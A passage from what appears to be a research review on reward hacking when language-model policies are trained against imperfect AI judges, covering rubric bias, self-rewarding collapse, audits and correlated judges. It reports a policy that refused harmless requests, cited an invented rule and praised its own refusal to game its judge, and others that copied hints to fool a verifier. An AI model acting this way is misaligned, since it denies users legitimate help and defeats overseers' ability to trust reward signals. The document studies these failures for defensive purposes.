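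The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

In the earlier formula s = r + b, the rubric defines a score s with a bias b towards coverage. A more accurate judge measures s more accurately but does not remove b. Even so, overall quality fell less with the stronger judges here. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

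In the comparison without a rubric, the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they may introduce their own bias towards the untrained policy's shorter responses. HealthBench scores cannot resolve this, because 76% of the weight in the benchmark's rubrics also rewards including content.

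### Policies that misled both judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B both as the reference judge and as the source of labels for the training judges, whereas the reference judges in the rubric studies had no part in creating the training judges. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, for responses to general requests. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those had learned to do so by imitating the reference judge's reasoning.

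They then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. With judges that scored immediately, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but the reference judge's score rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With judges that imitated the reference's reasoning, the reference judge's score kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

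Reading the responses showed that those last runs had failed, even though they were successful by the test used in the other studies. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower there.

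Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set did not predict these differences. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics written by the reference | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
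| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the reference | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the reference | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point, and the only other difference between them is imitation of the reference judge. A plausible explanation is that imitation passed on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. It may also have removed many weaknesses that only the training judge had, leaving the policy mostly with exploits that worked on both judges.

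These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose safest judge did not write out its reasoning. That judge only had to match an answer to a key, while the judges used by Liu and colleagues had to decide what a good answer was.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, and judges with 92% or more improved it. Between those levels, accuracy is a poor predictor of whether the policy will improve.

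Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied only whether a judge marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards. If all eight responses in a group meet the same four of five criteria, true-or-false verdicts give them equal rewards, while ratings can still distinguish them.

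Of three output formats, having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, although the judge was most accurate with this format in only five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explaining first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict.

Most of these gains are small. For example, using ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts raised one policy's HealthBench score from 0.261 to 0.269. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is from the same model family as the judge that gained most from ratings, so part of the improvement could reflect scoring tendencies the two share.

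### When the policy supplies its own reward

The policy and the judge share the most errors when the policy is its own judge. In majority-vote training, the policy answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1.

Suppose that of eight answers to a problem, five are 12, two are 15 and one is 9. If 12 is correct, the rewards are perfect and J is 1. If 15 is correct, the vote accepts five of the six wrong answers and rejects both correct ones, so J is −0.83. The vote is therefore a perfect judge when the policy's most common answer is correct and a harmful one otherwise.

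Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure how closely a reward follows the policy's own opinion. Let r_i be the reward that answer i receives, and r̃_i the reward it would receive from the policy's own vote. For a group of G answers, the self-feedback bias rate is

1 − (1/G) · Σ |r_i − r̃_i|.

The rate of agreement with the majority vote is always 1 for majority voting itself. In the example, a judge that accepts only the two answers equal to 15 disagrees with the vote on seven of the eight answers, so its rate is 1/8. A judge that shares the policy's misconception accepts the five answers equal to 12, which matches the vote on all eight answers and gives a rate of 1.

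A perfect judge also scores 1 whenever the policy's majority answer is right, so a high value indicates a fault only when that answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that judge-based rewards followed the policy's opinion less closely overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, rewards that followed the policy more closely improved training when the majority was right and reinforced mistakes when it was wrong. At the same total error, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones.

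In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model did as well as it did when trained with the answer key. Later the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues also tuned the training settings of five self-rewarding methods, and performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

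Their theory explains part of this. If the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, fully optimizing one round of rewards under a KL penalty β multiplies its odds:

p/(1 − p) → e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Under the formula with β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds, whether or not the answer is correct. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

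Convergence of this kind makes the rewards less accurate even if no majority answer changes. At first, when the majority answer is wrong, the judging rule still rejects most other wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. If the policy then gave each initial majority answer every time, only 37% of the rewards would be correct. The judging rule would be the same, but it would produce more false positives because the policy had stopped giving other answers.

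The theorem assumes that majority answers stay fixed, so it cannot explain why test accuracy eventually collapses. He and colleagues trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, and the share of correct rewards fell below 1% for all of them after 14 to 195 steps. Majority answers that were once correct had evidently become wrong. The policies may have learned to give consistent answers regardless of the problem.

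Runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable over 600 steps, but in runs on 512 or more, the policy exploited the reward. Test scores improved even when the policy trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong. He and colleagues think that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only locally and leaves its general reasoning intact.

Self-grading can work when checking is much easier than solving. In another experiment, He and colleagues had Qwen3 models combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether their own expressions were correct. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 and recovered to above 0.5, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned model succeeded with only one of the two wordings of the request to check.

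### What a reference judge can certify

The training judge's score is r + b_T and the reference judge's is r + b_R, where r is the true reward and b_T and b_R are the judges' biases. The gap between the scores is b_T − b_R, so the true reward and any bias the judges share cancel out. If the gap widens, the judges' biases are diverging on the policy's responses, but a gap that stays small doesn't mean that either score is accurate.

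Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference judge cannot make its score fall while the other score rises. They acknowledge that their test cannot rule out the possibility that the reference judge's errors change with the policy, as apparently happened in the experiment of Liu and colleagues.

A reference judge can be quite inaccurate and still detect exploitation, but its J must be clearly positive on the policy's current responses. In the earlier example, the policy drifts from correct answers to persuasive wrong ones. If the reference judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of plainly wrong ones and half of the persuasive wrong ones, its score falls from 84% when correctness peaks to 52% by time 100, when only 5% of answers are correct. If it instead accepts 95% of the persuasive wrong ones, as the training judge does, its score rises from 90% to 95% over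 the same period.

Whether it has one depends partly on how the two judges are related:

| Study | Training judge | Reference judge | Known connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Rules plus a 1.5B or 3B model | GPT-4o with the answer key | None disclosed |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI made both training judges and one panel member |
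| Yang, Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None disclosed |
| Liu and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3 | GPT-OSS-120B | The reference labelled the training judge's data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B is a sibling of the reference |

Judges from different developers are not necessarily independent, as Kohli found with nine judges. Mahmoud and colleagues count a new credit as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it, so a training judge's error goes uncounted if even one panel member shares it. Their figures of 39% and 65% are therefore more likely too low than too high, and they say they cannot rule out failures that the panel and the training judges share.

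Agreement with people is limited evidence that a judge is reliable in training, because researchers usually measure it on ordinary responses. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but it had an answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. The panel and the strong training judge both scored about 80 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure. The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points lower, yet training against it went far worse. The graded responses came from GPT-4 models, so these scores do not establish how reliable the panel is on responses from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to raise a judge's scores.

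Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that needs no reference judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking partway through training, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Because the check uses the rubric as its standard, it cannot detect that the rubric is incomplete.

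People can also read the policy's responses from late in training, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented rules. This takes less work than finding rare errors before training, because training makes high-reward exploits more common. If 10% of the final responses use an exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one of them. The reader still has to recognise the exploit, which is easy for an unwarranted refusal but much harder for a plausible but false medical claim.

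## Methods that need weaker assumptions

The corrections for random noise assume constant error rates, but a policy that learns a judge's weaknesses changes those rates. Several newer methods drop this assumption and usually require true labels for a small number of responses instead.

### What the training record leaves undecided

Moya and colleagues prove that the designer needs some information beyond the verifier's verdicts. As before, their verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, called hacks. They assume a generous training record with every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The proof compares two possible worlds:

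1. In world A, every response the verifier accepts is correct. In world B, some accepted responses are hacks. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both.
2. Training starts from the same policy with the same random choices, so the first batch of responses is identical.
3. The verdicts are identical too, which makes the update and the next batch identical. By repetition, the two records match at every step.
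4. An alarm computed from the record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds. Its detection rate in B equals its false-alarm rate in A.

Knowing that hacks exist does not help to find them. If we swap the labels of all accepted responses in world B, the correct ones become hacks and the hacks become correct, but the record stays the same. A guess about any accepted response that is right in one world is then wrong in the other, so every method based on the record alone is wrong at least half the time in one of the two. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

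For example, the record of the earlier judge that overrates persuasive wrong answers shows one kind of answer slowly replacing another. It would look the same if the persuasive answers were correct. That judge also rejects some correct answers, but Moya and colleagues note that allowing false negatives does not remove the ambiguity.

A KL penalty cannot resolve it either, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If half of the starting policy's responses are accepted, a penalty of strength β keeps the divergence below 0.5/β under exact gradient ascent. With β = 10, the probability of a hack can change by at most 16 percentage points in either direction. With β = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

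These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every labelling consistent with the verdicts. A person who reads the responses can exclude many of those labellings, because they know things that are not in the verdicts, such as that a blank page does not answer a question. Liu and colleagues used such knowledge when they read their policy's outputs and found the invented rules.

Applying the condition for when hacks gain on correct responses also requires true labels, because it compares the average gradients of the two groups. In simulations with known labels, Moya and colleagues started with two thirds of responses accepted and varied the share of hacks among them. Correctness kept rising when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness eventually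 fell.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the responses the verifier accepts to check whether they are truly correct. This method requires no assumption about how the verifier's false positives are distributed, but it does require that the audits are accurate and cover the hacks the policy produces.

Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability of a hack. Ordinary training follows g. Subtracting a multiple of h makes hacks less likely, but it can also make correct responses less likely because both depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that points along g before subtracting it:

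correction = −λ · (h − (g·h/|g|²) · g).

This *projected* correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, whatever the correction takes from hacks it adds to correct responses. Suppose g = (3, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 4. The rates of change are then:

| Update | Correct | Hacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +6 | +3 | +9 |
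| With unprojected correction | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| With projected correction | +10 | −1 | +9 |

Their theorem assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy produces. Hacks then become rarer and correct responses more common whenever λ times the squared length of the projected h exceeds g·h, which in the example means λ > 3. A second part of the theorem follows the share q of hacks among accepted responses over time:

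q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D/4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes towards hacks, and κ measures how effective the correction remains throughout training. If D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound falls towards 5%. A stronger correction lowers that value, but the theorem does not guarantee that hacks disappear.

Auditing everything would defeat the purpose of a verifier. If the designer instead audits each accepted response with probability ρ and weights each hack found by 1/ρ, the estimate of h is still correct on average. At ρ = 25%, each hack found counts four times, which makes individual updates noisier.

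Moya and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2-0.5B with GRPO. The model had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a table. The verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits, and every prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint was a reward hack. The results are averages over five runs of 320 training responses each.

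| Training | Correct | Hacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| All accepted responses audited, projected | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| All accepted responses audited, unprojected | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| One in four audited, projected | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| One in four audited, unprojected | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

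About 72 audits per run were enough to reverse the outcome. The projection mainly sped up learning. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the version without it was slightly more accurate by the end.

Auditing was unusually easy in this task because a program supplied exact labels and there was one obvious hack, which made up 39% of the starting policy's responses. Seventy-two random audits would probably miss a much rarer hack at first, but audits that continue during training can catch it once it spreads.

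### How many labels a judge can save

Trusted labels can also help measure the policy's accuracy. The designer has judge verdicts on many responses and true labels for a few, and wants to combine them.

The *misclassification correction* uses the trusted labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then computes

accuracy = (share accepted − FP) / J.

The correction for random noise needs the judge's error rates to be the same on labelled and unlabelled responses. *Prediction-powered inference* does not need that assumption. It uses the trusted labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts this from the judge's average verdict. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. On 200 labelled responses, it accepts 78% when only 60% are correct, an average error of 18 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. The errors may follow any pattern,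 as long as the labelled responses are a random sample from the same source as the rest. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the misclassification correction, and that for pass-or-fail labels the tuned version is the best possible. The paper also estimates how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 for the rest. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the misclassification correction and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals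 roughly 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges' verdicts apparently added very little.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, derive a limit on what a judge can contribute. Let R be the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true label. No unbiased method that uses only verdicts and labels can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of

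1 / (1 − R²).

If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model responds correctly, R² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor could be as high as 4.

This limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, and it matters less when checking is much easier, as with many number puzzles. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass-or-fail verdicts on two benchmarks, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

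Neither paper trains a policy with these methods. The methods estimate an average and do not determine which responses to reward, but a designer could use them to decide when to stop training.

### Why trusted labels go stale

The table returns to the training run with the judge that overrates persuasive answers, to show what happens when a designer collects trusted labels once and reuses them. Two columns give the accuracy the designer would calculate from trusted labels on the starting policy's answers, regardless of how many labels there are. The last two give the number of new trusted labels needed for a standard error of two percentage points, first without the judge and then with unlimited judge verdicts.

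| Time | Truly correct | Accepted | Misclassification correction, old labels | Prediction-powered inference, old labels | New labels, no judge | New labels, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 46% | 40% | 40% | 600 | 292 |
| 2 | 71% | 75% | 79% | 69% | 519 | 366 |
| 4 | 83% | 87% | 96% | 81% | 357 | 343 |
| 6.1 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 84% | 323 | 323 |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 107% | 88% | 121 | 121 |

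The number of new labels needed is θ(1 − θ)(1 − R²)/0.02², where θ is the share of correct responses. At the start, the judge reduces this number by just over half. By time 4, when the judge's errors begin to matter, it agrees with the truth on 79% of responses while the policy is right on 83%, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels, and the actual reduction is only 4%.

At the end of training, the policy is right 5% of the time, but the old labels imply an accuracy of 88% or an impossible 107%. Twenty new labels would be enough to reveal the error, because the chance that five or more of those responses are correct is about 0.3%. The designer therefore has to collect trusted labels on the current policy's responses, and keep collecting them as the policy changes.

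Old labels can still be useful if only the share of correct responses has changed, because the misclassification correction relies on error rates that stay the same. In simulations reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), this correction was within 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average when the share differed between the labelled and test data. A method that converts judge scores directly into expected quality was off by up to 14 points, though it was more precise when the share was the same in both.

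However, error rates often differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. The misclassification correction, using one model's error rates for both, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

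Prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead when it used labels from each model's own answers, but it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing labels, but this check is not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was statistically compatible with zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. These results compare two separate models. A policy under training may change less between checkpoints than these models differ, but it changes in whatever direction the judge rewards.

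### Trusted labels for a reward model

A reward model needs more than an average, because it has to score individual responses. As mentioned earlier, *CleanRM*, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate separate error rates for each response. It assumes that these labels reveal how the rates vary, and works in four steps:

1. A small neural network predicts FN and FP for each response.
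2. The method applies the correction for class-conditional noise with these rates, which turns each noisy label into an estimated true label.
3. It compares these estimates with the trusted labels by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of data points to another. Matching is cheap when two responses have similar embeddings and similar labels.
4. It adjusts the network to lower the total cost, then trains the reward model on the corrected loss.

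The trusted labels provide information about similar responses elsewhere in the dataset. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data in three public datasets as trusted and flipped labels in the rest with probabilities that depended on the response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, CleanRM's reward model explained 80% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 65% for training on the noisy labels without correction and 77% for the best competing method. Using a single error rate for all responses reduced CleanRM's result to 69%, so most of its gain over uncorrected training came from letting the rates vary.

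These reward models were also used to train policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B reached a safety score of 0.79 with CleanRM, 0.75 with the best competing method, and 0.67 without correction.

This experiment tests CleanRM during training, but not with a judge whose errors change in response to the policy. The researchers fixed the noise in advance and took the trusted labels from the same dataset as the noisy ones. If the policy starts producing a persuasive kind of answer that the dataset lacks, CleanRM has to extrapolate because it has no trusted labels for similar answers. A designer could add trusted labels for new responses and refit the reward model during training, but this would require continued labelling.

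### When the trusted labels are wrong

All these methods treat the trusted labels as true. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but doubtful for datasets with many annotation errors, like the database queries that Zhu and Kang corrected, and for items with several reasonable ratings, like some of the comments that Guerdan and colleagues studied. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts, so human labels are not automatically trustworthy.

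How much harm a mistaken audit does depends once more on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the auditor misses a share m of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of correct responses, whatever their content. The estimated hack gradient is then, on average,

(1 − m)·h + f·(g − h) = (1 − m − f)·h + f·g,

because g − h is the gradient for correct responses. The projection removes the term f·g. What remains is the right correction multiplied by 1 − m − f, which is the auditor's own J. An auditor with 5% of each error therefore weakens the projected correction by a tenth without changing its direction. The unprojected correction keeps the extra term, which works against accepting anything, correct responses included. This gives the projection an advantage that the digit experiment could not show, since its audits were exact.

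The argument fails if the same persuasive answers fool both the judge and the auditor. The audits then find few hacks, and only of kinds the policy is already abandoning. Using a stronger LLM as the auditor moves the independence assumption from the judge to the auditor. The stronger model may satisfy that assumption better, but designers cannot tell from the training record whether it does.

### Combining judges that share errors

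If no single judge is reliable enough, a designer may use several. Majority voting works well when judges err independently, but Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, and ignoring such dependence can cause worse problems than wasted votes.

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, and correct and wrong responses are equally common. Three judges accept a response and two reject it. If all five err independently, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the response is correct by 4 and each rejection divides them by 4. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the response has an 80% chance of being correct. But if the three accepting judges are closely related models that always agree, they count as one vote. The odds are then 1 to 4, and the response is probably wrong. Each judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing the judges separately would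 not reveal the difference.

Adding judges can also make a shared error more likely to affect the final label. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting any given confident wrong answer, independently of the other judges, a majority vote of nine judges accepts it 90% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 accepts it 98% of the time. The policy is then rewarded for these answers more reliably than it would be with a single judge.

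An Ising model, originally a model of magnets, can represent dependence between pairs of judges. Write v_i = +1 if judge i accepts and −1 if it rejects. For each true label, the model gives a set of votes a probability proportional to

exp(Σ a_i·v_i + Σ c_ij·v_i·v_j),

where a_i reflects how readily judge i accepts, and the coupling c_ij is positive if judges i and j tend to agree beyond that. The second sum runs over all pairs. Dividing the probability for correct responses by the one for wrong responses gives the evidence from the votes. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the couplings. If two judges agree more often on wrong responses than on correct ones, their agreement is itself a warning, which no weighted vote can express.

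This model drops the assumption that judges err independently, but adds many quantities to estimate. With nine judges, it has 9 values of a_i and 36 couplings, one for each pair of judges, under each of the two true labels, which makes 90 in total. It also describes dependence only between pairs of judges, whereas a preference for a certain tone may affect all nine at once.

CARE, a confounder-aware aggregation method presented at ICML 2026, instead models hidden causes that influence several judges together. A simple model of this kind treats judge i's score as

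a_i · quality + b_i · tone + independent noise,

where quality and tone are unrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance between the scores of judges i and k is then a_i·a_k + b_i·b_k. Exchanging the names "quality" and "tone" leaves all these covariances the same, so they cannot establish which hidden factor the designer wants to reward. Something else has to settle it, such as a judge known to ignore tone, or trusted labels. The earlier problem of separating a judge's bias from the true reward returns here with several judges in place of one.

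The dependence between judges can also change as training changes the policy. If the policy adopts a tone that all the judges overrate, their errors become more correlated than they were on the starting policy's responses. Estimates of couplings or hidden factors made before training then become outdated, as do estimates of error rates.

The same problem affects any attempt to aggregate correlated evidence, a concern Bowkis and colleagues raised in May 2026. Suppose ten separate checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten checks miss the flaw once in ten billion cases. If half of each check's misses come from one blind spot they all share, all ten miss it in about 5% of cases. Adding another ten checks with the same blind spot would hardly lower that figure.

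### Debate with errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving's sketch of a debate protocol for UK AISI instead assumes bounded corruption, meaning that at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers to the small questions in a debate are wrong. Those errors can follow any pattern.

An ordinary debate is vulnerable even if ε is tiny. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 steps, all of which must be valid, and the judge is wrong about up to 1% of them, or ten steps. A debater who can find one of these errors can make the judge reject a true claim or accept a false one. An error-tolerant protocol has to reach the same outcome no matter which small fraction of the judge's answers is wrong.

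Some arguments can tolerate a few wrong answers from the judge. If a claim requires at least 600 of 1,000 pieces of evidence to be sound, and 700 are, ten wrong answers cannot change the result. A long proof has no such margin, because every step is essential. Repeating a question does not add a margin, since a judge with a systematic error will give the same wrong answer again. The debaters would need to find several arguments for the conclusion that do not depend on the same mistaken answers, and a true claim may not have them.

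The limit ε must also hold for the questions that trained debaters actually raise. Measuring ε on these questions again requires trusted answers, which are hardest to get where debate is meant to be used.
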